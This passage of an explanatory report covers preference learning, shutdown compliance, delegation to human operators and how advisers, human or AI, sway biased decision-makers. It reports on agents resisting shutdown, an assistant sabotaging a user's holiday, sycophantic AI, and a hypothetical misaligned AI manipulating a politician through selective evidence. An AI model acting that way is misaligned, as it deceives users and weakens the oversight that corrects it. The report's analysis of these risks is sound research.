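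Unfinished tasks can outweigh a reward for complying with a shutdown instruction. If complying is worth 10 and each unfinished task is worth 4, the agent complies when one or two tasks remain and resists when three do. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers its tasks only to choose among options that are equal in this respect. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction. They suggest building this ranking in, because an agent may not learn it reliably from examples of people's preferences.

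A strict ranking removes the agent's own confidence from the decision, as the argument about the 100 agents requires. It would also let the toddler stop the self-driving car. Benavoli and colleagues say that something must therefore be ready to bring the system into a safe state when it shuts down, as a qualified pilot does when someone turns off an aircraft's autopilot.

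## Can an agent learn what a partly rational person wants?

The drinks robot could work out what a customer wanted despite her mistakes because it assumed that she presses the right button more often than the wrong one. It could not have learned this from her orders alone.

Say another customer orders tea every morning. There are at least three readings of her behaviour.

| Reading | What she values | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
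| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Tea over coffee | Picks what she values more | Tea |
| Fully mistaken | Coffee over tea | Always picks what she values less | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Both equally | Orders tea whatever the drinks are worth to her | Either |

All three readings predict tea tomorrow and every day after, so a helper learns nothing by watching her longer. The second reading sounds absurd for tea, but a smoker who wants to quit might describe buying cigarettes similarly.

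Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no behaviour is enough by itself to determine what a person values. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by what she values, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

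Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, already had a milder version of this problem. Several reward functions may fit a person's behaviour because the observer has seen too few situations, and seeing more of them narrows the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Without further assumptions, whatever a helper does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

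### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program has to contain enough to reproduce the person's behaviour. Given a program for the behaviour, each of the three readings needs only a little more code:

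- Rational: whatever she does scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score.
- Fully mistaken: whatever she does scores −1, everything else scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score.
- Indifferent: everything scores 0, and the planner ignores the scores.

All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation most people would give, based on ordinary human values and biases, is probably longer because it has to state how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation has to specify how much of each price is due to this effect.

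Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour gives a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour. The second explanation is almost exactly as short, because it differs only by two minus signs.

The argument is limited because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the other three. But the mirror image is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

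Readers questioned the idea in comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's informal account of it. One reader gave chess programs as an example of agents with clear goals. Armstrong replied that a program that protects its bishops might have the goal of keeping them, or might have the goal of winning but overrate them.

The same reader proposed looking at how choices change with experience. Someone offered a cupcake or a cricket might pick the cricket at first and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably pick the cupcake and smile. This is good evidence that she prefers cupcakes, as long as she is learning to get what she wants and not to avoid it. Even then, her choices may reveal little else. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies cases where the observer knows only that the learners eventually do about as well as if they had known the best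 action. In general, the observer can infer their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others.

People often agree about when someone else is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A machine would also need such assumptions to work out what a person wants.

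### Assuming that better options are more likely

The usual assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. If *U*(*c*) is the expected value of option *c* to the person, she chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(*β* *U*(*c*))

The rationality parameter *β* measures how reliably the person picks better options. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always picking the best.

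If two options differ in value by *d*, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*βd*)). Suppose tea is worth 2 to a customer and coffee 1. She then orders tea 50% of the time if *β* is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

A helper infers what a customer prefers from what she orders. If she orders tea 73% of the time, *βd* must be about 1, so tea is better for her. The assumption rules out the reading that she is fully mistaken, which would need a negative *β*. It also rules out indifference, because an indifferent customer would order each drink half the time.

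Economists use the same formula but explain it differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In economists' models, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because the observer doesn't see everything they see. The two explanations fit the customer's orders equally well but call for different kinds of help. If her coffee orders are slips, a helper should always bring tea, but if she orders coffee on days when she has slept badly, it should bring what she orders.

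The assumption can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The method suits route choice because travellers probably pick better routes more often than worse ones.

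### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Getting only the level of randomness wrong is often harmless. The customer's orders reveal the product *βd* but not *β* and *d* separately. A helper that assumes *β* is 2 when it is really 1 thinks tea is better by 0.5 instead of 1, but it still brings tea. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this kind of error only rescales the inferred rewards.

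A helper that has to guess *β* should probably guess low. In simulations reported in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating a person's rationality worked better than overestimating it and, with little data, better than using the true value. One likely reason is that a helper that thinks the person rarely makes mistakes will treat each mistake as stronger evidence of what she wants than it is.

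Mistakes that mostly go the same way are a bigger problem. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. If three quarters of people pick the wrong answer, the formula implies that this answer is better by 1.10/*β*. Changing *β* changes how much better it seems, but not which answer seems better, and more data only make the helper more confident in the wrong one.

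Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Developers often train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter and colleagues simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, on questions covering about 30 cognitive biases. They then compared a fixed *β* with one that a second language model lowered whenever a choice looked biased.

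| Training | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None on these choices | 42.4% |
| Fixed *β* | About 1.8% |
| *β* adjusted for each choice | 67.6% |

The adjustment works only if the second model detects the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every bias the model detected over 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to tune the method and to correct the second model where its output tended to be in the wrong direction. These answers served as a normative assumption, which is reasonable for probability puzzles, but there is no known correct answer to how much a person should value privacy. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

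Very mild errors in the assumed model can also lead to very large errors in the inferred values, as Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude from their analysis of the standard models of behaviour in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, a person might take a treat worth 10 today over one worth 12 tomorrow because she is impatient. A helper that assumes she is patient infers that she likes the first treat more, so it brings her that one even when both are available today.

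### Can a helper test for bias?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an observer who sees only a person's choices can tell if she is biased. Suppose a diner is learning which of two restaurants is better. One serves a good meal 80% of the time and the other 60%, but she mistakes half of the good meals for bad ones, so the restaurants seem good to her 40% and 30% of the time. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner whose restaurants really are good 40% and 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know how often each restaurant serves a good meal can therefore only guess which diner he is watching.

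Unlike the first diner, a diner with confirmation bias mistakes bad meals for good ones when she expects a good meal. She can get stuck at the worse restaurant forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by arranging a long enough run of bad meals at a restaurant she strongly believes in. An unbiased diner eventually leaves, but the biased diner stays. The test doesn't detect the first diner's bias, because she recognises bad meals.

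This shows that a helper can learn more by intervening than by watching, but the test works by deliberately making things go badly for the user. The helper also has to know beforehand what form the bias would take.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that many of their apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time and computing power. A helper would then give more weight to choices a person made after long thought. They say this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The assumption makes the fully mistaken customer implausible, since lack of time doesn't explain why someone would pick the worse drink every morning. It helps less with biases that persist however long people think.

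### Handing the dangerous actions to a person

A helper that is unsure what to do could also let the person act, and learn from what she does. In the off-switch game, the human only approves or stops the robot's plan. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, instead studies agents that can hand individual actions to a human. Kosoy calls this human an advisor, but in this report's terms the human is a delegate, because she chooses the action herself. We will call her the operator.

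The main purpose of delegation is to avoid traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it, and the other breaks the machine permanently. The agent doesn't know which is which.

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, but here a single error breaks the machine permanently. If each button is equally likely to be the bad one, the agent breaks the machine on its first press half the time. Its regret is the difference between what it earns on average and what an agent that knew the machine would earn. Over 10,000 presses, its regret is 5,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of presses. If the agent were learning successfully, it would lose a smaller share of the possible earnings as the number of presses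 grew.

Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after falling into one. Kosoy points out that neither assumption is acceptable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery.

### When the agent delegates

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works or what its operator values. The operator knows both but is only partly rational. The agent can act itself, or delegate to her and see what she does.

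An example from the comments has three buttons. One gives a reward of 1, one gives nothing, and one breaks the machine. Suppose there will be about a million presses, value is scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and the operator chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a *β* of 100,000 on this scale.

- She practically never breaks the machine, because that would lose almost the whole total.
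- One payment is worth only a millionth of the total, so she presses the paying button just 52.5% of the time and the useless one 47.5%.

An agent that always delegated would therefore get little more than half the possible total, while one that watches a few thousand presses and then copies her most frequent choice gets more than 99% of it.

In general, Kosoy's agent delegates when every action it could take itself has an expected loss, by its current beliefs, of at least

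1/(*β* *t*<sup>1/3</sup>)

Here *t* is the horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter. In the example, this threshold is a tenth of one payment.

One commenter explained where the cube root comes from. A stricter threshold prevents more of the agent's mistakes but makes the agent delegate more often, and the operator makes mistakes too. If the threshold is 1/(*β* *t*<sup>1/*x*</sup>), the agent's choices lose up to about *t*<sup>1−1/*x*</sup>/*β* in total, and delegating loses about *t*<sup>2/*x*</sup>/*β*. Both equal *t*<sup>2/3</sup>/*β* when *x* is 3. For the loss to shrink to nothing as the horizon grows, *β* must grow faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the operator has to be more careful when there is more to lose.

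Another commenter raised several objections:

- *An operator who sometimes makes mistakes will sometimes fall into a trap.* Kosoy agrees, but under her assumption the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows.
- *If a trap is bad enough, the agent should always ask.* Kosoy replies that no trap is infinitely bad in her model, because total value lies between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore accept a small enough risk.
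- *Any fixed chance of falling into a trap makes regret grow in proportion to time.* Kosoy answers that the chance isn't fixed, because both the agent and the operator adjust their behaviour to the horizon. If the chance were 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, the average loss would rise from 100 rounds to 1,000, but it would fall as a share of the total.

These replies are mathematically sound, but the guarantee is about long horizons and doesn't establish that a particular operator is careful enough for a particular task.

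Kosoy also allows for an operator who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent considers those beliefs well calibrated, it ends up doing about as well as the policy that is best according to her beliefs. This result resembles Demski's policy alignment.

The model covers "corrupt" states, in which someone has manipulated or replaced the operator, as long as it is possible to avoid them for a long time without losing much. A commenter noted that, under Kosoy's definition, being hit in the face with a brick on round 2 counts as avoidable even if it is certain to happen, because the damage doesn't last. The condition therefore only matters for lasting failures.

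### A "merely sane" operator

In the three-button example, the operator has to press the best button more often than any other, or the agent will copy the wrong one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the operator avoid traps and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. Someone who pressed the useless button 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time would qualify.

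In return, the agent has to see the rewards itself.

| | Inverse version | "Merely sane" version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the reward | Only the operator | The agent too |
| What the operator must do | Almost never enter a trap, and favour the best action | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a good action |
| Environments covered | Very general | Finitely many states and actions |
| Delegations over a horizon of *t* | About *t*<sup>2/3</sup> | About *t*<sup>1/4</sup> |

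In the 2019 version, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and what the operator might do in it. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely each now is, and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the operator might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the operator never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, since it would otherwise have to guard against them forever.

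Kosoy proves that total regret then grows no faster than *t*<sup>3/4</sup>. Leaving out constant factors, this bound is 1,000 rounds' worth of reward over a horizon of 10,000 rounds, with 10 delegations. Over 100 million rounds, it is a million rounds' worth, with 100 delegations. The bound therefore falls from 10% of the total reward to 1%.

The constant factors are large, however. With *N* hypotheses, the bound on regret includes a factor of at least *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, which is about 32,000 for a thousand hypotheses. Unless another, unspecified constant is very small, the bound isn't useful until the horizon exceeds about 10<sup>18</sup> rounds. The agent might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

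One step in the proof discards states the agent can never reach from its starting point. This step leaves traps in place, because the agent can reach the broken machine from the working one, even though it can't go back. Because of this step, one commenter wrongly suspected that the result covers only environments where every state can be reached from every other, which would rule out traps.

Kosoy says the assumption is still unrealistic for humans. She also says the model is unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the operator must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The weaker assumption also leaves the original question unanswered, because an agent that sees the reward only has to learn how to get it safely, not what the operator wants.

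### When one person wants several things

The discussion so far has assumed that a person has a single set of values. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based on ideas by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that people often have conflicting motives, so the question of what a person wants has several answers. It models a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a process that turns the parts' wishes into actions.

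Suppose an employee has two motives, ambition and friendship, which rate her evenings as follows.

| Evening | Ambition | Friendship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work late | 10 | 0 |
| Dinner with friends | 0 | 10 |
| Work a little, then a late drink | 6 | 6 |

She acts on whichever motive is stronger that day, so she works late half the time and has dinner with friends the other half. Each motive gets 5 on average. She never picks the compromise, although it would give each motive 6. A helper that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the compromise is the worst of the three options.

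A helper could treat a person's actual choices and requests as what she wants. The essay warns that a capable helper might then change the inner process that produces them. If asked to make her more productive, it could make her stop caring about friends, family and art.

The helper could instead serve the parts directly and find a better compromise between them. This works well for the employee's evenings. But in another of the essay's examples, a man asks an AI assistant to choose a holiday for him and his partner. The assistant works out that he would want to break up if he reflected for years, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

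Asking people how they want to settle their inner conflicts doesn't necessarily help, because they can disagree with themselves about that too. Bargaining between a person's motives may favour those that are easier to compute. The essay also discusses a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If no other policy would be better for all of them, the machine must increasingly favour the party whose beliefs best predict what it observes. For a person's motives, this would mean neglecting one because it came with less accurate beliefs, which the essay calls somewhat cruel.

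One commenter proposed that AI systems simply do what people say and avoid damage. The reply was that almost any action risks some damage, so an AI that followed this rule strictly could end up doing nothing. Another reader pointed out that people disagree about what counts as damage, such as whether leg-lengthening surgery does.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. Preferences change over time and between situations, and people often construct them on the spot from deeper reasons and values. There may be no common scale for comparing some of these values, such as privacy and convenience in the case of the employee who reversed her choice from one day to the next.

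One proposal is to model decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The second step may leave some options unranked, and a helper that knows this can present the choice to her instead of inventing a ranking.

They suggest that the target should be standards that suit an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. Under reasonable standards, a travel assistant would not sabotage the holiday, whatever it concluded about the relationship, and it would not need a complete account of the traveller's values to know this.

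This is an advantage when inferences about values are fragile, because role standards can limit the harm from a wrong one. But the assistant still has to know what kind of holiday he would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the other person's goals. The assistant therefore still needs an assumption about how his choices reflect his goals.

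## What should an adviser tell a powerful decision-maker who reasons badly?

A decision-maker may misread the evidence and choose badly even when his adviser knows exactly what he wants. If she can't overrule him, she can only change what she tells him. She can report what she believes, explain it, select or exaggerate the evidence, stay silent, or refuse to help.

Suppose a patient should switch to a new drug if its chance of working is above 0.6. He initially puts the chance at 0.5. His doctor shares his values, has read the trials, and correctly puts it at 0.7, but he gives her report too little weight.

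### When an accurate report leads to the wrong choice

Measuring beliefs in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), helps because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A probability of 0.5 is 0 in log-odds, and 0.7 is 0.85. Suppose the patient moves only 40% of the way towards the doctor's report on this scale. If she honestly reports a probability of 0.7, he moves from 0 to 0.34 in log-odds, which is a probability of 0.58, so he stays on the old drug. If she reports a probability of 0.8 instead, he reaches a probability of 0.64 and switches.

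| What the doctor does | Patient's belief | What he takes | Expected value to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing or refuses to advise | 0.50 | Old drug | 60 |
| Reports 0.7 | 0.58 | Old drug | 60 |
| Reports 0.7 and explains, so that he moves 60% of the way | 0.62 | New drug | 70 |
| Reports 0.8 | 0.64 | New drug | 70 |
| Shows only the favourable evidence | 0.64 | New drug | 70 |

For the last row, suppose her 0.7 rests on two independent trials. The favourable one would justify 0.8 by itself, and the unfavourable one 0.37. If she shows him only the favourable trial, everything she tells him is true, but it has the same effect as the false report.

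An explanation doesn't have to persuade him fully, because he would switch if it moved him just 48% of the way. She could ask what he now thinks the chance is and, if he says 0.58, go through the trials with him. This takes time and may fail, but it may help him weigh the evidence better next time.

Silence can be the best choice if he makes the opposite mistake and overreacts to her reports. Suppose he puts the chance at 0.5, she thinks it is 0.58, and he moves twice as far as he should. An honest report takes him to 0.66 and he wrongly switches, whereas he would have stayed on the old drug if she had said nothing. However, a patient who expects a report may draw his own conclusions from her silence.

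People often give advice too little weight, which Schultze (2018) describes as a general result of research on advice-taking. But this can depend on the question. In an experiment summarized by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), people used advice less than their advisers wanted on easy questions and more than their advisers wanted on hard ones. On hard questions, advisers wanted people to move about a quarter of the way towards the advice, but people moved halfway.

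The doctor also has to know why the patient declines. He may have understood the evidence correctly but value the old drug more than she thinks. Her exaggeration would then push him into a choice that is wrong by his own values.

### The same exaggeration from an adviser with other values

Now suppose the manufacturer pays the doctor for each prescription, and the drug's true chance of working is 0.4. If she reported this honestly, the patient would estimate the chance at 0.46 and rightly decline the drug. If she reports 0.8, he estimates it at 0.64 and switches to the drug, which lowers his expected value from 60 to 40. The well-meaning doctor also reports 0.8, so the patient can't tell the two doctors apart.

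A patient who expects exaggeration will correct for it. If he learns that the well-meaning doctor says 0.8 when she believes 0.7, he treats her 0.8 as 0.7 and ends up at 0.58 again. If she keeps raising her number in response, as in the dose example, he eventually learns from it only that she wants him to switch, and he can no longer tell a good drug from an excellent one.

Even an exaggeration that works can do harm later. The doctor chose 0.8 for one patient and one decision. Suppose the patient repeats that figure to his sister, who weighs evidence correctly but should take the drug only if its chance of working is above 0.75. She will then take it by mistake, which the true figure would have prevented.

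### Persuading someone who misreads evidence

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, in which an adviser commits in advance to an investigation, to listeners who make systematic mistakes. One of the rules they cover is

new odds = (likelihood ratio)<sup>*β*</sup> × (old odds)<sup>*α*</sup>

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who updates correctly has *α* = *β* = 1. The patient's *β* is 0.4. Someone with an *α* below 1 neglects base rates, meaning he gives too little weight to how common something was to begin with.

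The rule changes the result for the prosecutor and the judge. As before, 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the prosecutor designs the investigation that gets the most convictions.

| How the judge updates | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 60 | 70% |
| Too little (*β* = 0.4) | 38 | 92% |
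| Neglects base rates (*α* = 0.5) | 76 | 54% |

A judge who updates correctly convicts if an investigation's result is at least 2.3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The judge who updates too little convicts only if it is at least 8.3 times as likely. To convince her, the prosecutor has to design an investigation that points to guilt for only 12% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. Her mistake therefore makes her verdicts more accurate, but the same mistake harms the patient, whose doctor shares his goals.

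De Clippel and Zhang find something similar for a firm that wants to sell a product. A customer who updates with a bias against the product may do better on average than one who updates correctly. They also prove that, within a large class of updating rules, no rule is better for the adviser than another in every possible decision. So an adviser can't assume that she will get her way more often, or less often, with a listener who reasons badly.

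Timing can matter too. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies a listener whose belief moves only part of the way from its old value to the correct one. Suppose it moves 40% of the way, and a test proves that a drug will work for him. His belief that it will work rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A second conclusive test raises it to 0.82, though it would tell a rational person nothing new. Azrieli and Das find that in many standard settings an adviser gains from giving such a listener information in steps, which is never true if the listener updates correctly. Giving information in steps offers the honest doctor an alternative to exaggerating, though a dishonest doctor can use it too.

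An adviser who speaks to many people at once is less able to correct for their mistakes. In a voting model from *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), people interpret the same public evidence in favour of what they want to be true, so the beliefs of a proposal's supporters and opponents diverge. A politician who exaggerates enough to correct one group's belief makes the other group's belief less accurate.

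### Recommending a smaller change

A decision-maker may also reject good advice because he has reason to distrust advisers. In *Paternalistic Persuasion*, Ballyk (2024) tested whether well-meaning advisers account for this distrust.

In the experiment, one of three pots in a row contains a seed, and the chooser tries to water it. He earns $16 if he waters the right pot, $13 if he is one pot away and $10 if he is two away. The seed has a 9 in 20 chance of being in pot 1, 7 in 20 for pot 2 and 4 in 20 for pot 3. He waters pot 1 unless he accepts a recommendation to switch. One time in three, the recommendation comes from an adviser who knows where the seed is and has the same payoffs as the chooser. Otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends pot 3.

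A chooser who hears "pot 3" should refuse even if all human advisers are honest, because accepting earns him $12.59 on average and refusing earns him $13.41. An adviser who knows that the seed is in pot 3 should therefore recommend pot 2, which the chooser will accept, so that he gets $13 instead of $10.

In an average round, 70% of choosers accepted pot 2 and refused pot 3. But only 21% of the 67 advisers made the best recommendations in the first round, while 63% named the right pot every time. After 20 rounds with feedback, 45% made the best recommendations. When Ballyk let advisers choose a separate response to each strategy a chooser might follow, 78% responded correctly to the one most choosers followed. Only 6% named the right pot whatever the chooser would do, so a dislike of lying doesn't explain the earlier results. In a second experiment, Ballyk sometimes asked advisers to predict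 what choosers would do. When asked, 32% made the best recommendations at first and 68% did near the end.

Ballyk concludes that advisers do better when they consider which recommendations people will accept. For example, if a patient has ten drinks a week and would ignore advice to cut down to two, his doctor could suggest five. But unlike the advisers in the experiment, she can also tell him that two would be best and that five would already help, so he understands the risk and has a first step he can accept.

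A well-meaning adviser may also be biased about what is good for someone else. In a review of the psychology of advice, Cain (2015) reports that advisers with no money at stake tend to recommend more caution than they would choose for themselves. A doctor who exaggerates to protect her patient may therefore steer him towards a choice she would not make in his place.

### Telling people what they want to hear

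Advisers also change their advice to please the listener. *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 346 participants. Participants saw photos of properties, each with a price 20% too high or too low, and advised another person which it was and how much to bet. They advised first without knowing the other person's opinion, then again on the same properties after seeing it. The other person was fictitious, and the researchers set the opinions so that half disagreed with the participant's first advice.

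In the first study, advisers expected a bonus that depended on the listener's rating of them. The odds that their advice agreed with the listener's opinion were about 1.9 times as high once they had seen that opinion. In the second study, the bonus depended on accuracy, and the odds were still about 1.6 times as high. Advisers moved towards both correct and wrong opinions, but more towards correct ones.

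Some of this shift may be sensible, because the participants knew little about property prices and another person's opinion is evidence. But when they later advised on the same properties without seeing any opinions, those who believed they had a new listener dropped more of the earlier listener's views than those who still had the same one. This suggests that part of the shift was social. In the last two studies, the listener accepted or rejected each piece of advice immediately, and advisers learned to give the kind he accepted.

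AI systems do something similar, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing in *Science*, found that AI models asked for personal advice endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments where participants talked to an AI about real conflicts they had with other people, sycophantic AI made them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model. Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust* summarises research in which participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and judged the two equally neutral.

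*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and cares about both accuracy and how well off that person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what he would like to believe. Someone who underestimates this tilt mistakes flattery for information, so his political preferences distort his factual beliefs.

A sophisticated person expects the AI to slant its advice and corrects for the predictable part. But he still learns less, because the AI also makes its messages depend less on the facts. Egorov and Sonin find that greater sophistication can help people interpret advice but make the communication itself worse. Similarly, in the dose example, a patient who corrects for the doctor's small bias gets only vague messages and ends up worse off than one who takes her literally.

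In the model, knowledge of the subject has a better effect than sophistication about the adviser, because better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. The distortion matters most when a person's preferences and beliefs diverge, as when someone hopes a tax cut will raise growth but doubts that it will. An auditor can therefore vary a test user's stated preferences and beliefs separately to measure how closely the AI's answers follow the facts.

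Sycophancy may do less damage than these results suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice generally reduced polarisation because the information it provided had more effect than its flattery, although more sycophantic versions reduced it less. Their participants did not prefer more sycophantic AI, and the leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. Flattery probably does more harm in a personal quarrel, where the AI gets only one side of the story and has few facts to offer.

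### How persuasive are AI advisers?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives each group's effect on agreement, in points, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

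| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much further AI moved people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. Some of them later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words.

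The AI's lead seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also could not tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

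In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect on someone's opinions, but it can strongly influence a decision they make the same day.

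These results are encouraging for the honest doctor, because giving an under-reacting patient more facts is likely to sway him. A dishonest adviser can use the same method with false claims or one-sided facts.

The participants had short text chats with strangers, whereas a decision-maker may use the same AI adviser for years. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such long use makes persuasion easier. In its main example, an AI gives a politician months of surprising advice that turns out to be right, then tells him that a loyal aide is undermining him. He has no special reason to doubt this claim, and the reports and staff opinions he might check it against also depend on the AI. The AI may not need to lie, because it can highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. According to the essay, the truth would probably not win out,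 because people who distrust a very capable adviser fall behind those who trust it.

The scenario assumes that the AI is already trying to deceive people, so it says nothing about how likely that is.

### Should an adviser make a conflicting party more competent?

Besides trying to influence single decisions, the adviser could teach the decision-maker to reason better. If they share values, she should do this whenever it is worth the effort. If their values conflict, better reasoning will help him avoid mistakes that hurt them both, but it will also help him pursue aims that hurt her.

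Suppose a minister makes ten important decisions a year. Seven are about flood defences, and each one he gets right is worth 10 to him and 10 to his adviser. In the other three he is trying to silence critics, and each time he succeeds, the adviser loses 30. He now chooses well by his own values 60% of the time, and she could raise that to 80% by teaching him.

- On floods, she gains 7 × 0.2 × 10 = 14.
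- On critics, she loses 3 × 0.2 × 30 = 18.

The adviser is better off not teaching the decision-maker to reason better. If she lost 20 instead of 30 each time he succeeded against a critic, her loss would be 12 and she should teach him. If she can improve only his flood decisions, for example with a better forecast, she gains 14 and loses nothing. An adviser whose aims conflict with the decision-maker's should therefore prefer help that applies only to their shared problems over general lessons in reasoning.

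An adviser has the strongest reason to help when the decision-maker's mistakes would be disastrous for everyone. Two hostile nuclear powers would both suffer if one mistook a flock of birds for missiles, so each has a reason to help the other read its radar correctly. Helping is hardest to justify when incompetence is the main thing that protects people, as with a secret police force that keeps arresting the wrong suspects. Even there, better reasoning could reduce harm to people the police never meant to target.

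A minister who learns to reason better may see that a compromise with his critics serves him better than a fight, but he may also see how to win the fight. Better reasoning also changes how he uses advice. If he has been misreading honest reports, they become more useful to him. But he may become easier to manipulate if his stubbornness was forcing others to bring him strong evidence, as with the judge who updates too little.

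The same calculation applies to an AI adviser whose values conflict with its user's. It would gain by helping her with everything they both care about while leaving her bad at checking its work. So even if an AI has made her much better at her job, she can't conclude that it would also teach her to notice its deceptions.

### Rules for AI advisers

AI developers write documents that set out how their models should behave. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes text for such a document, which the research organisation describes as exploratory and very tentative. Under the draft, an AI is an adviser and not a decision-maker. It should:

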